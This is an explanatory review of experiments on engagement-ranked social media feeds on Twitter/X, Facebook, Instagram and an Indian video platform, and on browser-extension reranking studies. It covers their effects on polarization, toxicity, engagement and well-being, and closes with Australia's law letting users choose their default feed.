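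For years after Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a holdout group of users on chronological timelines. In *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (2022), Jack Bandy and Tomo Lazovich used this group to study tweets that were insulting but broke no rules. Such tweets made up a slightly smaller share of ranked timelines than of chronological ones, but people with ranked timelines looked at more tweets and so saw more abuse in total. With invented numbers, a person who looks at 100 chronological tweets, 2% of them abusive, sees 2 abusive tweets, while a person who looks at 130 ranked tweets, 1.9% of them abusive, sees about 2.5. Whether ranking protected people depends on whether the harm comes from the share of abuse in a feed or the amount.

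### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, came out of a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), from the lead author's university, gives the sample as 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, who all agreed to take part. Nearly 7,200 people on Facebook and 8,800 on Instagram got a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The rest kept the ordinary ranked feed.

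According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the researchers expected the chronological feed to make people less polarised, but also less informed about the campaign and less politically active. People on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms, and they liked, commented and reshared less. They spent some of that time on rival platforms instead, with use over the whole study rising by 2.19 hours on TikTok (36%) and 5.63 hours on YouTube (20%).

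The content of the Facebook feed got better in some ways and worse in others. Uncivil posts fell by almost half as a share of what people saw. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% and posts from opposing sources from 20.7% to 18.7%, while moderate and mixed sources gained. Political content increased. The share from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%, as mentioned earlier, but Andrew Guess, the study's lead author, says in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023) that these sources had made up less than 3% of the feed to begin with. The increase was therefore at most about two posts in every hundred.

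The surveys found that these changes had no significant effect on *affective polarization*, meaning dislike of supporters of the opposing party, or on polarization over issues. Political knowledge and turnout did not measurably change either.

The null result could have several explanations even if ranking does have political effects. Political news made up only about 6% of the ordinary feed, and people also get news from television and from each other. Guess pointed out that some participants had been on Facebook for more than a decade, so three months without ranking may have come too late to undo its influence. People on the chronological feed also still read posts by friends whose feeds Meta continued to rank.

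Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it could not veto the findings. Michael Wagner, an outside academic whose job was to evaluate the project, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### The emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) made a more specific criticism in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment. The company wanted to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election, when false stories about voter fraud were spreading. Participants on the ranked feed were therefore not using Facebook's usual ranking, and the 2023 paper did not report the changes.

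Using another Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% after the election. The original experiment had found that this share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, then without them the share would have been only about 22% lower in the ranked feed, roughly half the reported difference.

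This calculation is rough because the two studies define "untrustworthy" differently and nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the changes applied. A surge of election rumours may also have hidden part of the changes' effect, in which case the ordinary ranked feed was worse than estimated.

Guess and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in their paper by acknowledging that the results might have been different if they had compared the chronological feed with another ranking system. That caveat is fair, but it doesn't cover a ranking that changed partway through the experiment. The change also makes the null result on attitudes harder to interpret, because Facebook's usual ranking might have been more polarising than the emergency version, and switching from it to the chronological feed might have had a measurable benefit.

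### X in 2023

The Meta experiment could only test the effect of removing ranking, because all its participants were already using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of adding it. X let users choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following", so the researchers didn't need the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it. The experiment ran for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

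Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The experiment randomly assigned about half of each group to switch feeds. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and those who stayed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on | Effect of switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
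| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed any political activist account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

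All the effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant at the 5% level except the one on activist accounts, and none of the effects of switching it off are significant. The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, which is a small change for one person but a large one for seven weeks of a changed feed.

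People changed their opinions about the news without changing their party loyalty or coming to dislike the other side more. The effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization was −0.004 standard deviations. Most of the shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Switching ranking off did not reverse the shift in opinions. The combined index moved by only 0.017 standard deviations, if anything in a conservative direction. This half of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other half, so it would almost certainly have detected a reversal as large as the original shift.

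The researchers begin their explanation with what the ranked feed contained. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their feeds. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. From the chronological feed to the ranked one, entertainment accounts rose from 42% of posts to 52% and political activists from 22% to 27%, while news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%, though liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds.

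People then followed some of the accounts that the ranking had shown them. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase in follows of activist accounts came entirely from conservative activists. These new follows also changed the switchers' chronological feeds. If they had opened the "Following" tab, conservative accounts would have supplied 60% more of the posts there than for people who had not switched.

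Turning ranking off may have so little effect because long-standing users have already followed the accounts that the ranked feed promoted, and they still see those accounts' posts in a chronological feed. The same explanation fits the null result at Meta, where participants had used ranked feeds for years.

The explanation remains partly an inference because nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again. The people who switched it off were a different group from those who switched it on. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on these traits and got the same results, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. Nature Asia's description of a shift that persisted after people returned to the chronological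 feed is therefore stronger than the design supports.

Whether a more conservative opinion about Ukraine is a harm depends on one's politics, but a ranking can move opinions even when nobody has put politics into its objective. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative, and that users' opinions shifted as a by-product. Gauthier and colleagues allow for another possibility, that the effects depend on the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk. They also cite an earlier study in which Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company, which is some evidence for Quattrociocchi's explanation. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

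The experiment did measure user welfare. Switching ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on participants' life satisfaction. The extra time on X may still have helped or harmed them in ways the survey could not detect.

### Random posts in India

Even a chronological feed can be shaped by ranking, because a ranking algorithm may have suggested many of the accounts in it. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) avoided this problem by replacing personalised feeds with randomly picked posts. The experiment ran on a TikTok-like Indian platform that Kalra calls TipTop to hide its identity. TipTop has about 200 million users, few of whom follow each other, and its ranking is designed to maximise the time they spend there.

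From February 2023 until the end of the year, about 2 million users received random posts and 6 million kept their personalised feeds. They did not know they were taking part. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users who had chosen Hindi, and concentrated on "toxic" posts, especially those attacking India's Muslim minority. Kalra identified toxic posts using Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to make somebody leave a discussion.

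In the first month, average time on the platform fell by 35%, from close to 7 hours to about 4.5. People viewed 14% fewer posts and 27% fewer toxic ones. On these averages, about half of the fall in toxic views came from people viewing fewer posts overall, and the other half from a smaller share of those posts being toxic.

Results differed widely between users, which the averages do not show. The table shows monthly figures for people who had seen the smallest and the largest proportions of toxic posts before the experiment.

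| | All users | Lowest earlier exposure | Highest earlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed, personalised feed | 19 | 10 | 38 |
| Toxic posts viewed, random feed | 14 | 13 | 19 |
| Change in all posts viewed | −14% | No reduction | −23% |
| Change in toxic posts shared | −20% | No increase | −34% |

Personalisation had been giving toxic posts to people who engaged with them and keeping them away from people who didn't. An objective that counts time spent has no term for hatred, so the same calculation can protect one user and feed another's prejudice. Replacing personalised posts with random ones was worse for users who had seen little abuse, at least by this measure, and better for those who had seen a lot. The people these posts attack would presumably benefit from the fall in sharing, but the experiment did not measure the effects on them.

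Showing users fewer toxic posts did not remove their interest in them. Users on the random feed shared fewer toxic posts overall, but were 18% more likely to share one when they saw it. Those with the highest earlier exposure also reported spending more time on other platforms, where they may have found the same material. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the random and personalised feeds. Kalra could rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points, but most of the shifts on X were about that size, so a slightly weaker effect in India could have gone unnoticed.

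Kalra concludes that people's tastes drive most of the sharing. In a model fitted to the data, a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces their sharing by only 0.16%. Simulations with the same model suggest that mixing varied posts into a personalised feed would reduce the spread of toxic content while driving away fewer users. Both results assume that tastes don't change, which seems more plausible over one year than over ten.

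The "random" feeds were only partly random. The platform's ranking represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers. To create the random feeds, engineers replaced each person's list with random numbers scattered around the control group's average. People therefore got something like an average user's feed, which is probably more appealing than a random selection from the 2 million Hindi posts that appear each day. The experiment measures the effect of personalisation, and broadly appealing posts may have kept some of their advantage.

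### What an off switch removes

No experiment described so far compared pure engagement ranking with no ranking, because turning off a platform's ranking also removes its quality signals and, at Meta, the surveys about longer-term satisfaction that Guess mentioned to Grossmann.

Suppose that untrustworthy sources supply 4 posts in every 100 in a chronological feed, 6 in a feed ranked only by predicted engagement, and 3 in the company's actual feed, which also uses quality signals. If an experiment moves people from the company's feed to the chronological one, untrustworthy posts will rise from 3 to 4 in every 100. Ranking will seem to protect users, even though ranking by predicted engagement alone raises the number from 4 to 6.

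Something like this probably happened at Meta. Under the emergency measures, the untrustworthy share fell by about a quarter while Facebook was still ranking posts, which shows how much the other ingredients can matter. Some Facebook employees have said that the company later withdrew the measures for the sake of growth. If so, Facebook had a feed that was better by this metric and gave it up to serve its own goals.

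Uncivil posts may be a better guide to the effects of engagement ranking, because the ranked feeds on Facebook and TipTop contained more hostility than the alternatives, though Twitter's ranked timeline contained slightly less. Definitions of incivility also differ between platforms, and a company that demotes abuse more strictly will get different results.

Switching off engagement ranking can change which posts are in the feed as well as their order. X's ranked feed added posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and those posts probably led people to follow new activists. A ranking that only reordered posts from followed accounts might have had a much weaker political effect, even with the same weights on likes and replies.

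These experiments are most informative about the decision an individual user faces. Someone who leaves Facebook's ranked feed can expect to use the site less and to see less abuse but more political and untrustworthy posts. The experiments are less informative about what would happen if everyone left the ranked feed, because people who post kept their usual incentives in every experiment. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* raises this limitation about the Meta study.

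The fall in use also doesn't show whether people are better off with ranking, since the lost time may have been valuable or merely moreish, in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense. To isolate the effect of engagement, researchers have to leave the ranking on and change one ingredient at a time. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design and test alternative rankings, comes closer to this approach.

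### Australia's choice of feed

Australia will soon offer millions of people a way to switch off recommended posts. Its Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, with a 12-month transition period. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to ask new and existing users whether they want their default feed to include recommended posts or to show only the friends and creators they follow. The plan is milder than the switch to chronological defaults that Hutchinson (2026) described in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, because the ranked feed remains available to anyone who wants it.

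The feed of followed accounts need not be chronological either. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) notes that the plan doesn't specify how platforms must order those posts, and the government is still consulting on the detailed rules. The main practical change is that users' choice of feed will last after they close the app. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return users to recommendations the next time they open the app.

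The experiments give some support to asking people early which feed they want. On X, the political effect appeared when people started using the ranked feed, and leaving it later had no measurable effect. New users who start with followed accounts might therefore avoid an influence that existing users can no longer easily undo. Pearlman (2026) reported in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have gone further and made the ranked feed opt-in. Three-quarters of participants on X were using the default feed, which suggests that the default matters, although some of them may have preferred that feed.

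There is much less evidence that the law will improve the quality of feeds or reduce political hostility. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced abuse but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources, and affective polarization did not measurably change in either the Meta or the X experiment. Platforms could limit the damage by applying quality signals to posts from followed accounts, which the law appears to allow. On an app like TipTop, where people follow few accounts, the alternative feed may have too few posts for anyone to want it.

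People who choose to switch off engagement ranking will also differ from those whom researchers assign at random. In India, the reduction in toxic posts was largest among users with the strongest taste for them, who seem the least likely to give up a feed that supplies them. The people who do opt out may already see little abuse, or may be tired of spending so long on their phones. Someone who wants to spend less time on an app has a reason to choose a chronological feed, because it reduces use, the same effect that companies cite against it.

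Australia could learn much more from the change if platforms sent the notification to a random sample of their users first and surveyed everyone a few months later. Australia would also need to record how each platform orders posts in the feed. If the rules let companies rank followed accounts by predicted engagement, Australians will be choosing a feed that none of these experiments tested.

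## Experiments that rerank feeds for another goal

A ranked feed on a computer has to pass through the user's browser, so researchers can change one thing about it, such as how many insults it shows, without the company's help. They can then measure how much the change reduces engagement.

### Changing the feed in the browser

A browser extension is a small program that a user adds to a browser such as Chrome. When a volunteer opens Facebook, the extension sends the text of the posts in the feed to the researchers' server, where a classifier scores them. The extension then hides, moves or adds posts before the volunteer has scrolled far. The control group installs the same extension, which records their activity but does not change their feed.

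The platform still chooses the posts that the extension reranks, so these experiments measure the effect of adding a second goal to engagement ranking. They don't show what would happen if a company built its whole system around that goal.

The method has other limits. Browser extensions don't work in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. People who browse on a computer and let researchers record their feeds may differ from other users. As in the experiments that switch ranking off, people who write posts keep their usual incentives.

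### Hiding toxic posts

The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), whose *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* is forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*. In the summer of 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts that didn't mention toxicity, and used a browser extension to record their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them.

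The classifier predicts what share of raters would call a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, including some texts that most raters would not have called toxic. This removed 6.6% of what the platforms sent and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

| Change caused by hiding toxic posts | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
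|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | −0.4 minutes (not significant) | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Adverts per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%, significant only at the 10% level) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | No significant change |

On Twitter, people also started 1.4 fewer sessions a day, down from an average of 5.6. At 2022 advertising prices, Facebook and Twitter together lost about $440 over six weeks, or roughly 60 cents per person in the sample.

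Likes, posts and shares changed little, but people opened the comments under posts 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter. Toxic posts seem to attract people who want to watch an argument without joining in. A ranking score based on likes would reflect little of this attraction, but one based on clicks or time spent would rank toxic posts higher.

Much of the time the three platforms lost went to competitors. People in the treatment group spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mostly social media sites such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. That is roughly four-fifths of the time the three platforms lost, which was about 2.3 minutes in total. A company that hides toxic posts would therefore probably lose less of its users' time if its rivals hid them too.

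The fall in users' own toxicity benefits everyone who reads their posts. It was much smaller than the fall in the toxicity they saw, which fits Kalra's conclusion from India that people's tastes matter more than their exposure. Part of the drop in their own toxicity may be mechanical, since a person who sees fewer insults has fewer to answer.

Any interference with a ranking tuned for engagement might lower engagement, whether or not the hidden posts are toxic. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that the mix of topics barely changed, and that an earlier experiment on Facebook reduced posts from like-minded sources without reducing time spent. Hiding random posts from a third group of users would have been a better check. The result is also less certain than it appears in the table. Under a more cautious calculation, which allows for each person behaving similarly from day to day, the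 fall in a combined index of engagement is significant at the 5% level for Facebook but only at the 10% level for all platforms together.

### Clicking on what one dislikes

Lower engagement would be bad for users if they had lost something they valued. To test this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 4,120 Americans from an online panel and told them about a possible job transcribing social media posts. Each person typed out two practice posts, the second of which had a toxic and a milder version. In one pair of versions, the writer said they hated Black people in the toxic version and Mondays in the milder one. In the other pair, the writer called the reader a moron, with an obscenity, in the toxic version and "very misguided" in the milder one. Participants could click a link under the post to read three comments, but this was optional and they weren't paid extra for it.

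About 34% of people opened the comments. The toxic versions raised that share by 6.1 percentage points, or 18% of the average. To measure user welfare, the researchers then asked people how much they would want to be paid to transcribe 100 posts. A higher price suggests that the person expects the posts to be less pleasant to read.

| Toxic version compared with milder version | Hateful post | Obscene insult |
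|---|---|---|
| Share who opened the comments | +9.4 points | +2.8 points (not significant) |
| Payment wanted for 100 posts | +$0.62 | +$0.03 (not significant) |
| Entertainment rating out of 100 | 24, compared with 35 | 39, compared with 34 |

The hateful post attracted more extra clicks than the insult, although people found it less entertaining than its milder version and wanted $0.62 more to read on. If clicks measured welfare, they should have wanted less. This is only weak evidence that people were worse off, because the difference is not significant without the participants from a pilot study. But neither kind of toxicity lowered the payment people wanted, so the extra clicks are not evidence that they were better off.

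The pattern resembles moreishness in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, since a person can dislike seeing an insult and still be unable to resist the replies. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) show that a platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful content if that content makes people stay longer. Harmful content lowers what users will pay, so a platform funded by subscriptions has no such incentive unless people value it because others use it.

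### Moving hostile political posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, targeted a narrower category of posts than toxicity scores, which pick up rudeness of all kinds. Their experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, used a language model to check political posts on X for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features, and such posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

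The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days with ordinary feeds, one group had hostile posts pushed far down the feed for a week, while another saw extra hostile posts at random positions. Each group had its own control group. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team didn't remove any posts, because of possible concerns about censorship.

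| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, from 0 to 100 | +2.1 degrees (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Change in anger while scrolling, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Two degrees is a small change for one person, but it equals about three years of the long-run rise in affective polarization in the United States. The Meta and X experiments with chronological feeds found no measurable change in affective polarization, perhaps because they changed many things about the feed, few of them related to partisan hostility. The changes in anger had disappeared by the final survey, so they were probably brief.

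Adding a few hostile posts seems to have had about as much effect as removing nearly all of them, though the intervals are wide enough that this may be chance. If it is real, a small increase in the weight on hostile posts could do more harm than an equal decrease would undo.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their experiment could easily have missed a drop caused by calmer feeds. People whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These relative drops of 16% and 38% would matter a great deal to a company if they were real, but a week of data from a few hundred people can't distinguish them from zero.

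### Five algorithms on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment large enough to detect smaller downsides. It tested three algorithms that a panel of academics had selected in a competition and two that the researchers chose themselves. Each participant's algorithm changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election, and by the last survey participants had been using the new rankings for three or four months.

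Such volunteers are unusual, because the team had to screen more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who completed a survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though the share who dropped out was similar for every algorithm.

- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, but also moved insults, moral outrage and similar material down.
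- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with political surprises, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted reports from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

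The second algorithm shows how a ranking score can contain another goal. It ordered posts by

score = B − ½D − ½T

where B is the average of six "bridging" scores, D is an average for divisive qualities such as fearmongering, and T is an average for toxicity. A post with B = 0.5, D = 0.2 and T = 0.6 scores 0.1, so it ranks below a duller but politer post with B = 0.2 and nothing divisive or toxic. The formula has no term for engagement. But it only reordered the first 50 or so posts that the platform had already chosen, so the result still depended heavily on the platform's own ranking.

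The table shows each algorithm's effect compared with the ordinary feed. Polarization is in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Affective polarization | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
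| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| *Add News* | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Taken together, the algorithms lowered affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing two and a half years of rising polarization. People seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change is statistically significant by itself. General trust in other people also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100.

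The algorithms had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other party, or well-being. None of them, including *Add News*, significantly affected knowledge of the news.

User experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers measured it by asking whether people had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Most of the fall came from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, which added posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow. The fall in user experience is statistically stronger than the fall in polarization. If the eight survey outcomes were independent, at least one would pass the 5% threshold by chance about a third of the time. Two facts support the polarization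 result, which are that the team had named it in advance and that all five estimates point the same way.

The paper's headline figures for the change in time spent are −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, +0.32 on X and −0.20 on Reddit. It presents them as the result for all five algorithms combined, but they probably cover only the two bridging algorithms, because they are almost identical to the figures it gives separately for those two. A simple average of all five gives −0.29, +0.13 and −0.12. This makes the increase on X look less general, although time there still rose under four of the five algorithms.

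### Why the costs differ

The title of the Challenge paper claims less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", while Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that platforms face a trade-off. For Facebook, the two experiments' results are more similar than their conclusions. The Challenge's effects look small when measured in minutes, partly because its extension recorded much less Facebook use to begin with than the other experiment did. The fairest comparison is with the Challenge's *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* algorithm, which is the most similar to hiding toxic posts.

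| | Average minutes per day | Change in minutes | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, toxic posts hidden, 2022 | 14.3 | −1.31 | −9% |
| Facebook, toxic posts moved down, 2024 | 5.6 | −0.37 | −7% |
| Twitter, toxic posts hidden, 2022 | 23.8 | −0.35 (not significant) | −1% |
| X, toxic posts moved down, 2024 | 3.0 | +0.48 | +16% |

Both experiments found that making the Facebook feed less hostile reduced the time people spent using it on a computer by about 5–10%. The results differ mainly for Twitter (now X).

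The amount of change to the feed doesn't explain the disagreement. Hiding toxic posts removed only about one item in 15, but it reduced engagement more than the bridging algorithms, which moved the average post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. Hiding a post is more drastic than moving it, and hiding a comment on Twitter could also remove the replies that depended on it. These differences may explain some of the lost sessions in 2022, but they can't explain why moving toxic posts down raised the time spent on X.

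Duration doesn't seem to be the reason either. If users slowly came to like a calmer feed, longer experiments would find a smaller loss of engagement. But the loss in the 2022 experiment was steady from week to week, and time on Facebook still fell in the Challenge, which lasted much longer. Duration matters mainly for Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, because its results after one week are consistent with both a large loss and none.

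The effect on time spent on X depended partly on which posts replaced the originals. *Diverse Approval* substituted posts with broad appeal and reduced time on X by 17%. *Challenging Stereotypes* substituted surprising posts and increased it by 12%, although its users reported worse experiences overall. Surprising posts may hold people's attention without benefiting them, as with the hateful post in the survey experiment. But *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* added no posts and increased time on X by even more, so new posts can't fully explain the results.

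The remaining possible explanation is the platform itself. The same algorithm reduced time on Facebook and raised it on X for the same group of volunteers. X's feed in 2024 evidently wasn't already keeping these people for as long as possible, because a change to it made them stay longer. One possible reason is that the feed rewarded something else. X's published code from 2023 gave replies a heavy weight, and posts that provoke replies may drive away some of the people who only want to read. If so, moving insults down served both users and the company. This is a guess, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the team doesn't know why the platforms differed. The increase came from people who already used X regularly. Time did not rise among those who had used it for less than five minutes a week.

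These experiments don't measure everything a company would need to know. Minutes on a computer are a poor measure of retention. The number of adverts people see may also fall faster than the time they spend, as it did on Facebook in 2022, because people who scroll less see fewer adverts. However, the volunteers' rival platforms kept their toxic posts in 2022, so the measured losses were probably larger than they would be under a rule that applied to every platform.

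### Whether calmer feeds help their users

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found that hiding toxic posts worsened readers' mental health, contrary to the assumption above that a less toxic feed does less harm. They hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and compared 664 people's answers to standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression. Symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the group with toxic posts hidden, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding randomly chosen posts for some of the control group had no effect on their symptoms, so the disruption of the feed did not cause the increase.

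Loneliness also rose, by 0.34 standard deviations, and the effect on mental health was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal acquaintances. The classifier counts a friend's furious post about a local election as toxic, but the reader also learns from it what the friend is up to. The researchers suggest that platforms could put warnings on such posts and let people choose whether to view them, or be more lenient with posts from friends than with those from celebrities and institutions.

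The finding is surprising enough that it needs to be replicated. More than half of the people who enrolled are missing from the main analysis, although dropout rates were similar across groups. In the larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* changed well-being by only 0.003 standard deviations, and the sample was large enough to rule out a fall of 0.15. But that algorithm left toxic posts available to users, and the study's questionnaire asked about good moods rather than symptoms. Moving hostile posts down may therefore be safer than hiding them, though nobody has compared the two directly.

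A toxicity score, like predicted engagement, is a proxy that can omit things people care about, such as companionship. It may still be worth using to benefit people other than the reader. In a 2022 experiment, hiding toxic posts made users' own posts less toxic, which helps the people whom hateful posts attack whether or not it helps the reader. None of these experiments measured the welfare of the people attacked.

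The effect on polarization could also be larger if a platform reranked everyone's feed, on phones as well as computers, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently. Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose such feeds.

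## Whether users want what engagement ranking shows them: surveys and audits

In the reranking experiments, researchers decided what a better feed would contain, and users did not always feel better as a result. Researchers can also simply ask users whether they want the posts that engagement ranking picked for them.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. The table shows how the ranked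 tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants more tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People liked the ranked selection slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets slightly less. If a yes counts as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, a standard deviation can't exceed one point, so the overall advantage is equivalent to at most 6 tweets in 100 moving up one step, such as from indifference to yes. The political disadvantage is equivalent to at most 18 in 100 moving down one step. The overall gain is small for a ranking that made people spend more time on the site in Twitter's own A/B tests.

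The ranked tweets left readers happier (by 0.12 standard deviations), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and calmer, because companies keep the versions of a ranking that bring people back. The ranked political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers with a worse opinion of that side. The study measured immediate reactions to single tweets, so these results don't contradict the Meta experiment, which found no change in affective polarization after three months.

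*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the ranking amplified emotional and toxic tweets. Twitter's own holdout experiment had shown a slightly smaller share of abuse in ranked timelines, so the result for abuse may depend on how abuse is defined or on the period studied.

### A feed ranked by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranks by stated preference. From each person's roughly 20 tweets, they kept the ten that person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, sad, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, so readers apparently mind political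 insults mainly when their own side is the target.

A different way of breaking ties avoided much of this problem. Suppose someone says yes to 6 of 20 tweets, no to 5, and is indifferent to 9. The feed has room for 4 of those 9, and choosing the least hostile 4 doesn't contradict any of the person's answers. When the researchers broke ties this way, hostility fell sharply and readers saw no more of their own side than before.

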